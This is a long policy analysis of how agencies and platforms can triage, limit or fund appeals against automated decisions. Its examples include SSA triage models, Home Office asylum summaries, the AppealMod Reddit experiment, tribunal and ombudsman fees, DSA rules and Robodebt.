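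Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that a national regulator has approved. The regulator can withdraw the status from an organisation that sends too many inaccurate reports. Trusted flaggers report other people's posts rather than appeal decisions, but a benefits agency could similarly prioritise appeals that an advice charity marks as urgent, if the charity's past claims of urgency had proved accurate. Claimants without a charity's help would then wait longer, so the agency would need to give them another way to show urgency.

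### Software that sorts and summarises cases

SSA also trained a model to estimate each pending appeal's chance of success, and staff generally worked first on those it rated most likely to succeed. The model predicted success in 10% of cases, but only 2.5 to 3% received fully favourable decisions, so at least 70% of its predictions of success were probably wrong. It was still useful because a wrong prediction only changed someone's place in the queue. SSA hid the predictions from the people deciding the cases to avoid influencing them.

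*Is This Not Enough?* (2026) notes that Canadian immigration officers don't see the rules that visa software uses to sort applications, or its analysis of each application. This protects the officers' independence when they review a case. However, the government's public assessment gives little detail about which features the software uses or how the sorting affects results, which makes a faulty ranking harder for auditors and applicants to find.

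Summaries can save time but also introduce errors. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a trial of a tool that summarises asylum interviews in Britain, used for first decisions rather than appeals. Officials who used it took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group, and a check of sampled decisions found similar quality in both groups.

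Specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore shows how officials performed without the faulty summaries, and the 23 minutes do not include the specialists' time. Even then, 23% of users who answered a survey were not fully confident in the summaries, though only 26 answered. The summaries also lacked references to the transcript, which made them slower to verify.

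The Home Office introduced the tool across the service in April 2026. Alsherif and Deen (2026) warn in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from a digital rights campaign, that it can leave out facts that matter to a claim. The minister, Norris (2026), said in *Asylum*, a reply to a parliamentary question, that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim. The risk remains because an official can decide a claim personally after reading a summary that omits the main fact. If 9% of the summaries at the benefits agency were faulty, 135 appeals a month could end up in the wrong place in the queue.

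Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman uses AI summaries to find urgent complaints and send them to the right team, but not to decide what to do about them. Nevada has gone further by having software draft rulings on unemployment appeals. The state had more than 10,000 of these appeals outstanding, about 1,500 from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The outlet later reported that in tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents, though the agency's director says his staff have fixed both problems.

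Nevada's contract requires the drafts to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. At exactly that rate, referees would still have to catch about 1,000 wrong drafts in a backlog of 10,000. According to an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, human review adds 10 to 30 minutes to the five minutes the draft takes. This saves a lot of time on an appeal that would otherwise take three hours, but almost none on a simple one.

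### Will appellants overstate their urgency?

If people can move up the queue by saying they face eviction, some will say so falsely, and a convincing letter is easy to write. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service estimates from a small sample that AI contributed to up to 35% of the replies it gets to its initial assessments. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights made 2,701 decisions on requests for emergency measures. It granted 222 and refused 495, and the rest fell outside the scope of the procedure. Most of the applicants whose requests were out of scope may have been honest but mistaken about what the procedure covers.

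The best protection against exaggerated claims of urgency is to rank appeals by facts that someone can check, such as a detention record or the date on an eviction notice. The agency already knows which payments cover rent, so it can rank most appeals without asking claimants how urgent their need is.

Requiring proof from everyone would exclude people in the worst situations. Staff at three of the five SSA offices where GAO conducted interviews said claimants had to document their financial need, although SSA policy did not require it. Under SSA's manual section *I-2-1-40. Critical Cases*, staff should accept a claim of dire need unless there is evidence against it, lean towards flagging the case, and remove the flag if the situation changes. An older version required them to verify suspicious claims before adding the flag. The newer approach seems better for rent cases because a false flag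 delays other people slightly, while a missing one can lead to someone losing her home. The agency could check a random sample of urgent claims afterwards and tighten the rule if many were false.

### When the ranking repeats the original mistake

Omar lost his payment because the tax file wrongly listed him as employed. If the ranking model uses the same file, it will estimate a low chance that the decision was wrong and put his appeal near the back of the queue. The people most harmed by a data fault could then wait longest to have it corrected.

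The agency should therefore use a separate model that relies on different evidence, such as whether the documents in a file conflict. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) tested separation in a simulation where language-model agents allocated resources. An agent that audited its own decisions flagged fewer than 1% of them, while a separate auditor flagged 7% to 62%, depending on the policy it was checking. However, a higher flag rate doesn't mean the flags are more accurate, and a separate model that also read the tax file would still be wrong about Omar.

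The same simulation compared two queues with equal audit capacity. The auditor caught 79% of biased decisions when reviewing the riskiest first and 56% when reviewing them in order of arrival, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.09). *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports a larger effect. Reviewing the 5% of hiring decisions that its method ranked as most biased found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%. The method ranks decisions by bias, so it would not help someone like Omar, whose problem is a wrong date.

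Ranking by predicted success can also preserve a mistake about the law. Suppose reviewers have followed the staff manual for years and rejected every appeal about late pay. A model trained on their rulings would give Ruth's appeal almost no chance of success and rank it last. Her appeal could show that the manual was wrong, but nobody would hear it, so the model would never receive a ruling that contradicted the manual. The agency can flag appeals that raise a new legal argument and hear a few of them regardless of score, much as the Strasbourg court gives high priority to structural problems it has not yet examined.

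Random audits can find mistakes that the model misses and the staff did not anticipate. Each month, the agency could fully review 50 random cases from those it had rejected as ineligible or ranked lowest. If a tenth of these cases deserved a reversal, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. But finding none in 50 would not prove that the ranking was safe, because an error rate of up to about 6% could still produce that result. The auditors would also have to apply the regulations rather than the staff manual. If they followed the manual, they would reject Ruth again and record the ranking as correct.

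SSA similarly extended its prediction model to look for claims that staff had dismissed on procedural grounds but that would otherwise have succeeded. An agency has reason to use both a model, which can search every file, and a random sample, which can find errors the model misses.

Auditing a sample of appeals does not replace reviewing each person's case. In a test on 11 appeals against refusals of medical care, *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) sent five clear cases to a queue where humans check only 10%. The software had upheld the refusal in two of the five. Under that rule, no human would review the cases of about 90 of every 100 patients whose appeals the software confidently rejected. The benefits agency could safely check only 10% of reversals, where an error costs it some money, and have a human decide every refusal. The 50 audits would take about 50 hours a month,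 so the agency would hear about 50 fewer appeals from the main queue.

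## Do limits on filing stop bad appeals or valid ones?

Ranking appeals does not reduce their number. The hypothetical benefits agency receives 1,500 appeals a month, half of them justified, and is still about 200 reviewer hours short. It could close the gap by adding friction, meaning effort, delay or cost that a person faces before anyone reviews her case. It could also set a rate limit, which caps or charges for the number of appeals one person or organisation can submit in a given period.

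Suppose a limit cuts the appeals to 1,200. The result depends on who gives up:

| | No limit | Mostly weak appeals lost | Mostly justified appeals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals filed | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Justified appeals filed | 750 | 720 | 550 |
| Appeals reviewed that month | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Suspensions reversed | 650 | 720 | 550 |
| Overturn rate | 50% | 60% | 46% |

Without a limit, reviewers get through only 1,300 appeals, so a limit that removes mostly weak ones helps more people than it harms. The overturn rate rises if the people who give up had weaker cases than average and falls if they had stronger ones. A higher rate doesn't show that a limit is harmless, because 30 people with justified appeals give up even when the limit removes mostly weak ones. The agency therefore has to count reversals as well as measure the overturn rate.

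Each kind of limit tends to keep out different people:

| Limit | How it works | Valid appeals most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | Caps filings per person in a period | Those filed by charities, or by people the software suspends repeatedly |
| Refilling allowance | Lets unused filings build up to a maximum | Those that follow a large batch of errors |
| Page limit | Caps the length of a submission | Complicated cases |
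| Structured form | Requires answers to set questions | Those of people who struggle with the language |
| Fee | Charges for each filing | Small claims and those of poor people |
| Refundable deposit | Returns the money if the appeal succeeds | Those of people without savings |
| Waiting period | Delays filing or entry to the queue | Urgent cases |
| Suspension | Temporarily stops handling a repeat abuser's filings | A good case that follows several bad ones |

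### Quotas and allowances that refill

A quota of 60 appeals a month would not affect Ruth, who has only one, but it could restrain a claims firm. The firm could still file 60 on the last day of one month and 60 the next day, leaving reviewers with 120 appeals in two days.

An allowance that refills prevents this. Suppose an organisation can hold at most ten filing credits and receives two every morning. If it uses all ten on Monday, it can file two appeals on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. After five days without filing, it has ten credits again. It can therefore file at most 12 appeals in any two days and 68 (10 + 2 × 29) in any 30.

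An advice charity would be under the same limit. If a faulty data match wrongly suspended 200 of its clients at once, the charity would need 96 days to file all their appeals. The limit would therefore do the most harm just after the agency's worst mistakes. A personal quota can also block valid appeals, because someone allowed two a year could not contest a third wrongful suspension. The agency can avoid both problems by giving everyone one appeal against each decision and limiting only repeat appeals against the same decision.

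Some scientific conferences limit how many papers each author can submit and reject the excess unread. Li, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Accept More, Reject Less*, list AI conferences with limits of between seven and 25 papers per author. Organisers often keep the papers with the lowest submission numbers. Since a paper counts towards the limit of every author on it, this method can reject more papers than necessary. Suppose the limit is one paper each. Ann and Bo wrote paper 1 together, Ann wrote paper 2 alone, and Bo wrote paper 3 alone. Organisers using this method would keep paper 1 and reject the other two, although rejecting only paper 1 would bring both authors within the limit.

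Li and Song's team simulated such limits on submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference that had no author limit. With a limit of seven papers per author, simple rules would have rejected 1,577 or 1,807 of the 11,672 papers from 2025, depending on whether the organisers updated each author's count as they went. Choosing which papers to reject more carefully would have met the same limit with 1,379 rejections. The paper's headline improvement of 19% is a difference of only five papers, 21 rejections instead of 26.

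Even the better method would have rejected almost 12% of the papers without anyone reading them. A student could have her only paper rejected because a senior co-author had submitted too many. The simulation can't show how many authors would have submitted fewer papers if they had known about the limit, or whether the rejected papers were any good. A benefits agency that limits how many appeals each charity can file could reduce the harm by delaying the excess appeals instead of rejecting them, and by letting the charity choose which clients' appeals go first.

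### One person with many accounts

A quota works only if the organisation can tell people apart. If each account can file three appeals a month, someone with 100 accounts can file 300. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Naito points out that a quota without identity checks gives people a reason to open more accounts, and that identity checks alone don't limit the number of appeals. People can borrow or buy real identities, so checks make the attack harder but don't rule it out.

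The benefits agency is less exposed to overload than an online platform because only people whose payments it has suspended can appeal. It can tie each appeal to a decision number, so a person with several email accounts would still have only one decision to appeal. A platform that accepts complaints about any post has no such limit.

Identity checks can also stop valid appeals. A platform user who writes under a false name for safety may choose not to contest a wrongly removed post rather than send in a passport. A homeless claimant may have lost her documents. If 2% of the agency's 1,500 appellants could not prove their identity, 30 people a month would lose their appeal, including about 15 who were owed money. The agency could accept confirmation from a caseworker or a shelter instead of documents. Naito also recommends keeping only a coded link between the check and the submission, deleting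 it once it is no longer needed for audits, and not sharing it with other institutions.

### A five-minute form on Reddit

The best evidence that making appeals take more effort can remove mostly weak ones comes from r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit with over 29 million members. Members banned by its volunteer moderators can appeal with a one-line message, but the moderators then have to look through the user's history and ask questions. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with moderators to build a system that shifts some of this work to the user.

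When a banned user appeals, a bot sends her a link to a form. She copies the stated reason for the ban, describes the rule in her own words, explains what happened and says what she would do differently. She also picks which of five sample comments the community should allow. Moderators don't see her messages until she has finished, and then they decide the appeal themselves. A few ban notices in a pilot gave no reason, so the researchers let those users skip the form.

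For four months in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned everyone who appealed to the usual process or the form:

| | Usual process | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators saw 30% of the appeals in the second group but granted about as many appeals as in the first. Users abandoned 91.3% of the appeals that language software classed as toxic. Half of the users who completed the form took less than four minutes and 50 seconds.

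The researchers also trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict from a user's first message whether their appeal would succeed. Each rise of ten percentage points in the predicted chance increased the odds of completing the form by about 40%. People whose appeals were stronger by the moderators' standards were therefore more likely to continue.

The experiment was too small to rule out that the form prevented some successful appeals. The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 fewer successful appeals in the form group to about 11 more. Users also abandoned about two-thirds of the non-toxic appeals. Atreja and colleagues describe the people who gave up as insincere or toxic, but they did not interview them and acknowledge that some may have struggled with a form in English.

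The moderators also favoured users who apologised and showed that they understood the rules, so they were not looking only for wrongful bans. A form that asks what someone would do differently suits a person who broke a rule and regrets it, but not someone who did nothing wrong. The benefits agency's form would need to ask which fact or rule the agency got wrong.

The 70% cut would leave at least 300 people with good cases at the agency without a review, whatever the form asked. Half of the agency's 1,500 appeals are justified, but it would see only 450 in total. In the control group, by contrast, only about 11% of appeals succeeded, so most could disappear without affecting the number granted.

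### When software fills in the form

The Reddit experiment ended in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. Atreja and colleagues chose open questions because regret is harder to fake in a written answer than with a checkbox, and they assumed that spam bots could not complete the form. A chatbot can now write a polite account of what happened in seconds, and an agent that controls a browser can submit it.

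One moderator had already told the researchers that once people know the expected answer to a standard question, "the value of the investigation is diminished." The form may still put off people who only want to insult a moderator, because they gain nothing by producing a polite answer. It would do much less to stop someone who wants 50 accounts restored. A chatbot could also help honest people who struggle with written English, so fewer valid appeals might be lost. It is hard to know which effect would be larger without a new experiment.

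A form can remain useful even if filling it in no longer takes any effort. If Omar's form asks when he left his job and for a payslip or his employer's name, the reviewer can check his answer in ten minutes. Software that writes the date for him can't make his employer confirm it. The agency should therefore choose questions for the information they provide, and let claimants answer by phone if writing is difficult.

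### When fees and lost help keep valid cases out

In July 2013 the British government began charging people to bring claims in employment tribunals. It wanted users to pay some of the tribunals' costs, and it hoped to deter weak claims and encourage settlements. Taking a claim to a hearing cost £390 for a simple matter such as unpaid wages and £1,200 for unfair dismissal or discrimination. People with very low incomes and savings could apply for a reduction, and a tribunal could order a losing employer to repay the fee.

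The number of claims fell by about two-thirds and stayed low. In *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), brought by a trade union, the UK Supreme Court struck down the fees because they prevented access to justice. The court found that since the fees began, the share of claims that succeeded had been consistently lower and the share that failed consistently higher. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, the share that succeeded should have risen.

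Those figures are an imperfect test because in 2014 the government also began requiring people to contact a conciliation service before claiming, and employers may have settled some of the strongest cases at that stage. But the number of claims had already fallen sharply by then, and small claims fell more than large ones. The court reasoned that a fee can prevent access to justice even for someone who can afford it, because no sensible person would risk £390 to recover £500 unless they were almost certain of winning and getting paid.

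A deposit that the agency returns after a successful appeal should, in theory, be better at separating strong cases from weak ones. If p is the chance of success and D the deposit, the expected cost is (1 − p)D. With a deposit of €100, someone with a 90% chance of winning expects to lose €10, and someone with a 10% chance expects to lose €90. But both must pay €100 at the start, which a claimant whose benefit has just stopped may not have. The repayment order in the British tribunals worked similarly, and claims still fell.

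Obstacles other than fees can also stop valid cases. In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), the economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied what happened when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices where staff helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. If 50 of every 100 applicants had previously succeeded, that would mean 10 fewer applications and 8 fewer awards.

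The number of recipients fell most among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education. Crowding at neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than the longer journey. Some people who missed out on an award may still have applied, but made a weaker application without help. Deshpande and Li studied first applications, not appeals, but an appeal requires many of the same skills. Their findings contradict the assumption behind an effort test, that the people who find the process hardest have the weakest claims.

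### Charging the representatives

Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, lets consumers file their own complaints for free but charges professional representatives, such as law firms and claims management companies, that file for them. These representatives often take a share of any compensation. The service reports that they brought about 103,000 of its 220,000 complaints between April and December 2024.

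Since April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service has given each professional representative ten free cases a year and charged £250 for each further case, returning £175 if the consumer wins. The ombudsman's own review, *Charging professional representatives*, reports that only 43 firms paid anything in the first year, while 443 stayed within the free allowance. The ombudsman upheld 37% of represented cases, up from 25%. Representatives abandoned or withdrew almost 27,000 fewer cases, and people brought 14% more complaints without a representative.

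The fee probably made representatives more selective, but it is hard to say how much of the change it caused. Around the same time, the financial regulator paused the handling of complaints about car finance commissions, which had been a large part of representatives' business. The ombudsman removed car finance from its comparison of outcomes, but some of the newer cases were still open. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Plans and Budget Consultation 2026/27* attributes an expected fall of 100,900 in all complaints largely to car finance, but also to measures such as the fee.

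The success rate could also have risen even if valid cases were lost. When the rate rises from 25% to 37%, the number of wins still falls if cases drop by more than about a third. Represented cases fell by 93%, from 29,300 in the last quarter of 2024 to 2,100 a year later, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers making “fewer but better” complaints to FOS* (2026), though these figures include car finance. The ombudsman's review confirms that the number of represented cases fell for every outcome, including wins.

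The fee filters claims by size as well as merit, and representatives told the ombudsman that they had dropped smaller claims. A firm that takes 30% of any compensation would receive £75 on average from a £500 claim with an even chance of success. The expected fee is £250 − 0.5 × £175 = £162.50, so the firm would turn the claim down. The same firm would file a £10,000 claim with a 10% chance of success, because it would receive £300 on average and the expected fee is £232.50.

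If a firm turns consumers away, they can still complain for free and keep all the compensation, so this fee is much less harmful than the tribunal fees. The 14% rise in direct complaints suggests that some people did this, but the review does not trace former clients. It finds no sign of reduced access in surveys of who uses the service. Representatives object that some vulnerable people won't complain without help.

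Since April 2026, most representatives have paid the ombudsman only when a case closes. They still brought few cases between April and June 2026: 1,800, or 3% of the total, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The benefits agency could similarly charge commercial firms after a free allowance, while exempting claimants and charities. That would discourage firms from filing hopeless appeals for a share of the payments, without charging someone like Ruth.

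### Suspending people who complain too often

A suspension can target people who have already misused the process, whereas a charge or a form affects everyone who has to pay or complete it. Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, requires platforms to stop handling complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning and for a reasonable period.

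The platform must assess each case individually, considering how many unfounded complaints the person made, what proportion of their complaints were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. The proportion matters because a charity that filed 300 complaints, 30 of them unfounded, would have a better record than a firm with 25 unfounded complaints out of 26. The platform must also explain its policy in its terms and conditions, with examples.

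Large platforms' first reports in a standard format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Maynard adds up the figures in a blog post, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, and counts 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube accounted for 1,516,915. Platforms suspended only 438 people or organisations for unfounded reports about other people's content.

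YouTube's figure, which amounts to more than 8,000 suspensions a day, is hard to reconcile with a rule about frequent abuse. YouTube reported only about seven million complaints in the same six months, so even if suspended people had filed all of them, there would have been fewer than five complaints per suspension. YouTube may count suspensions or complaints differently from other platforms, or apply the rule very readily. The totals don't show how many people it warned, how long the suspensions lasted or how carefully it assessed each case.

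A suspension can also block a valid complaint. A user might file five unfounded complaints about posts that broke the rules, and then have a sixth post removed by mistake. At the benefits agency, the sixth decision could concern a claimant's rent. The agency could refuse further appeals against the five decisions it had already reviewed but still hear her appeal against the new one. This would save less time than a suspension, and none on the first few unfounded appeals, since a reviewer has to read them to find that they are unfounded.

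### Charging by size and making people wait

Limiting the number of filings doesn't stop each one from getting longer. A page limit does, but it can cut off evidence in a complicated case, and people can pack more into each page. Naito notes that a language model can shorten a document to fit a limit while keeping its content, so reviewers may receive fewer pages, but ones that are harder to read. When the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims (the numbered statements of what a patent protects), applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

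Naito therefore proposes a score that combines several features a computer can count, such as pages, documents and legal provisions. If fᵢ is the count for one feature and mᵢ is the median in a fixed set of past submissions, the score is

S = ∏ max(1, fᵢ/mᵢ)^wᵢ

where each weight wᵢ reflects how much that feature adds to review time. An ordinary submission scores 1. An appeal with four times the usual number of pages and twice the usual number of documents scores 8 if the weights are 1. Because no feature counts for less than 1, a short letter can't cancel out a huge bundle of documents. Naito keeps the medians fixed so that longer AI-written submissions don't gradually become the new normal.

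Submissions above a threshold, or beyond a person's quota, must take a slower route. In Naito's example, someone goes to an office, proves her identity, waits, and proves it again before receiving a code that admits one submission to the queue. The waiting time is a base time multiplied by the ratio of S to the threshold. Naito prefers waiting to a fee because people differ far more in wealth than in the hours they have. Each submission requires a separate wait, so nobody can get a thousand submissions through at once.

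The scheme would be hard on Dev, whose finances are complicated enough that his appeal includes 36 documents, when a typical appeal has three. If his appeal is at the median in every other respect, his score is 12. With a threshold of 2 and a base time of two hours, he would have to wait 12 hours. He might be too ill to wait at all, while a claims firm could pay someone €15 an hour to do it and would still file any appeal of that size worth more than €180 to it.

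Naito acknowledges these burdens and doesn't recommend the waiting scheme as it stands. The scheme would need a maximum wait and exemptions for hardship and urgent cases. The score is also untested, so an institution would first have to check it against recorded review times.

A separate cap on reviewers' hours stops managers from rushing them, but it doesn't prevent a backlog. Load that grows by a fixed percentage eventually exceeds what steady hiring can handle, so Naito simulated how long different measures would delay overload. Under assumed growth rates, combining a quota with the score delayed overload by a median of three years more than hiring alone. If people learned to evade the score within about six years, the combination did better than hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulations.

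The quota was the more reliable part, keeping the load within capacity for the full 30 years of the simulation when only the number of submissions grew. It is also easier to introduce. In 2026, for example, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. But Naito accepts that such a quota is much harder to justify for courts, where people have a right to be heard. A benefit appeal is closer to a court case than to a preprint, because the agency has already stopped the payment and the claimant can't take her appeal anywhere else.

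## When should the limit fall on the automated decisions instead?

Quotas, forms and fees all restrict the people who appeal. An agency that can't review its appeals in time could restrict its own software instead. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the software, controls how many adverse decisions it issues.
2. Wrong decisions cause many of the appeals.
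3. An organisation that causes more appeals than it can review should bear the cost of the overload.
4. So when review is full, the operator should issue fewer adverse decisions or pay for more review.

### How much does the operator control?

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts automatically, is a clear case of an operator choosing how many decisions it makes. Officials had long compared welfare records with tax data, but before automation only 7% of the mismatches led to a debt (Carney, 2018, *Robo-Debt Illegality*). After automation, the number of debts rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week at the peak (Carney, 2026, *Australian Social Services Scandals*), without a similar rise in the share of recipients who owed money.

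Other operators have less control. A platform doesn't choose how many harmful posts its users write, and a benefits agency may have a legal duty to stop paying people who aren't entitled. But both still choose how certain the software must be before it acts without a human.

Wrong decisions cause many of the appeals in some queues but not in others. In the invented benefits agency, half of the 1,500 monthly appeals are justified. Suppose instead that the software made no mistakes and a claims firm filed 1,500 hopeless appeals. Suspending fewer people would correct no errors, and it would let the firm stop the agency from enforcing its rules just by filing appeals. The agency should limit the firm's appeals instead. An overturn rate near zero would suggest this situation, but only if the reviewers are reliable, since reviewers who shared the software's mistake would also overturn almost nothing.

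The claim that the agency should bear the cost is a moral one. It is reasonable because the agency chooses the software's threshold and saves money whenever a payment stops, while the claimant controls neither. Public money spent on reviewers can't be spent on benefits, which is a reason to prefer reducing wrong suspensions to hiring more reviewers, but it doesn't justify leaving the cost with people who were owed the money.

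### Withholding the least certain suspensions

Suppose the software scores how certain it is about each suspension, and the agency withholds the least certain 1,000 of the month's 10,000. At present, 750 of the 1,000 wrongly suspended people appeal, and 750 of the 9,000 rightly suspended, or one in 12. If these shares are the same at every level of certainty, and a share e of the withheld suspensions would have been wrong, each withheld suspension prevents on average

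0.75e + (1 − e)/12

appeals. The result depends heavily on how well the score identifies errors:

| Share of withheld suspensions that would have been wrong | Appeals prevented | Appeals remaining | Wrong suspensions prevented | People paid who weren't entitled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 150 | 1,350 | 100 | 900 |
| 40% | 350 | 1,150 | 400 | 600 |
| 70% | 550 | 950 | 700 | 300 |

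With triage, reviewers can handle about 1,300 appeals a month. If the score were useless, they would still be overloaded after the agency withheld 1,000 suspensions. If 40% of the withheld suspensions would have been wrong, withholding about 570 would be enough to prevent the overload.

The drawback is that the agency keeps paying some people who aren't entitled, and their number grows every month unless someone checks the cases. In the 40% example, reviewers would have 150 spare hours, enough for a ten-minute check of 900 of the 1,000 withheld cases. They couldn't spend all of that time on checks, because they would also have to review appeals from some of the people suspended as a result.

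A score based on the same faulty data as the decision can also be wrong even when it indicates high confidence, as it would be in Omar's case. So the agency has to test the score against a random sample of suspensions before relying on it.

Hiring more reviewers would clear the queue more cheaply. At €40 an hour, the missing 200 hours would cost €8,000 a month, and the agency wouldn't have to pay anyone who wasn't entitled. But the software would still wrongly suspend 1,000 people a month, and extra reviewers wouldn't help the 250 who don't appeal. Withholding suspensions helps some of those 250.

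### When waiting harms someone else

Delay can be dangerous if the decision concerns fraud or a threat to someone's safety. In *Governing Online Speech*, the law professor Evelyn Douek argues that content moderation at scale will always involve error, so enforcing rules is a matter of probability. An operator has to decide which errors do less harm.

Let H be the harm from acting against someone wrongly and B the harm from failing to act when action was right. Withholding the decision does less expected harm if

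e > B/(B + H)

If wrongly stopping a benefit does twice as much harm as paying someone who isn't entitled to it, the agency should not suspend the benefit when the chance that the suspension is wrong exceeds one in three. If leaving up a post with instructions for making a bomb does 19 times as much harm as wrongly removing it, a platform should remove the post unless the chance that the removal is wrong exceeds 95%.

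A uniform cap on decisions would therefore be a mistake. The platform should keep removing dangerous posts and pay for enough reviewers to correct its errors quickly. It can also choose a step that is easy to reverse, such as holding a suspicious transfer for a day instead of closing the account.

### Caps, pauses and charges

A cap tied to review capacity would limit the number of suspensions to

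reviewer hours available / (appeals per suspension × hours per appeal)

If there are 0.15 appeals per suspension and each appeal takes an hour, reviewers who can handle 1,300 appeals a month could support about 8,670 suspensions a month. Both sides could manipulate this cap. A claims firm could reduce it to 6,500 by adding 500 hopeless appeals. The agency could double it to more than 17,000 by making appeals so difficult that half of the people who would have appealed gave up. A cap based on the error rate in a random audit would be harder to manipulate, because it wouldn't depend on who appeals.

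An agency can pause one category of automated decision. For example, it could stop suspending people for a particular reason if reviewers reverse at least 15 of the latest 20 appeals in that category. If the normal overturn rate is 50%, this would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so testing 50 categories would produce about one false alarm per round. If a faulty category has a true overturn rate of 80%, the rule would trigger a pause about 80% of the time. During the pause, the agency should check a random sample of suspensions nobody appealed, since a high overturn rate may only mean that people with good cases were more likely to appeal.

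Counts of overturned decisions leave out some harmful ones. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who miss requirements attached to their benefits. It unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the Ombudsman's findings in Shepparton News. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* records that the department stopped making one class of cancellation on 24 September 2024. But the framework also issued temporary suspensions to 194,670 people in one quarter, about 30% of those subject to it. Carney explains that the tribunal couldn't review these because they weren't final decisions. He also argues that the government can't simply switch off the whole framework, since private companies operate it under long contracts.

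Charging the operator for review gives it a financial reason to make fewer mistakes. The Digital Services Act largely does this by making platforms pay the fees of the outside dispute bodies. Eder and colleagues argue that a platform can save on fees by moderating better, though they don't name one that has done so. Their employers, a dispute body and a company that sells moderation software, could both benefit if platforms acted on the argument.

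A charge for every case would make operators pay for other people's misunderstandings too. User Rights, the dispute body in Berlin, found 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible. Charging only for reversals is better targeted. Suppose the benefits agency saves €600 by stopping a payment for a month and must pay €2,000 whenever an independent reviewer reverses a suspension:

| | Least certain 1,000 | Other 9,000 |
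|---|---|---|
| Share reversed on appeal | 30% | 5% |
| Expected saving per suspension | €420 | €570 |
| Expected charge per suspension | €600 | €100 |

The agency would lose money on the least certain suspensions and still have reason to issue the rest. The figures depend on the assumptions that 40% of the least certain suspensions are wrong and that reviewers eventually hear every appeal. The charge must also come out of the budget of the managers who set the threshold, because they would have no reason to change anything if another part of government paid it.

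### When nobody reviews an appeal in time

The agency leaves about 200 appeals unreviewed each month. If reviewers choose cases at random, about 100 of those unreviewed appeals are justified. If the suspensions stand by default, the agency keeps €60,000 a month that it owes to wrongly suspended people and avoids paying €8,000 for reviewers.

If the suspensions lapse instead, the agency must make payments worth €120,000, half of them to people who aren't entitled. Hiring reviewers for €8,000 would cost much less. But people also have more reason to flood the agency with appeals, because a hopeless appeal now has a 13% chance of escaping review. Each extra appeal raises that chance for the others. If a claims firm adds 500, reviewers will miss 700 of 2,000 appeals, and the chance will rise to 35%.

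Provisional payments can reduce both problems. If the agency misses its deadline, it could pay the claimant's usual benefit until a reviewer decides, subject to these limits:

- one provisional award for each suspension, however many appeals arrive about it
- payment only to the claimant, through the bank account already on file
- at most two months' benefit, unless a quick check shows that the appeal has a reasonable chance
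- repayment in affordable instalments if the claimant loses

The agency would still lose money by being slow, so it would have a reason to hire reviewers. Someone whose appeal failed the quick check could get at most €1,200 and would have to pay it back after losing. A claims firm couldn't collect the money itself, but it might demand a share from clients who would later have to repay the whole amount. Some of the money would not be repaid, and an honest claimant who misunderstood the rules could end up in debt.

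On a platform, a similar rule could temporarily restore a long-standing account but limit its reach and block withdrawals. It should exclude cases where restoring the account could endanger others. The default also has to bind the platform, unlike the default decisions of Appeals Centre Europe.

The default can be simpler for debts, since the agency can wait to collect them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that the benefits agency stop recovering a debt while someone is reviewing or disputing it, unless the law expressly allows recovery. People who owe money would delay repayment by disputing the debt, but they wouldn't receive any new money.

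### Robodebt as a test

Robodebt shows how such limits might work on a real system, because the government had an independent tribunal and an ombudsman, and even paused the scheme for a time. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved, sets out how the department calculated debts:

1. It took a person's employment income for a whole year from tax records.
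2. It divided that income by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. It compared the average with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited her to prove that she hadn't under-reported.
5. If she couldn't, it demanded repayment of part of her benefit.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Her average for the year would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so the department would infer that she had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Carney reports that the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten recipients had stable incomes. He puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people.

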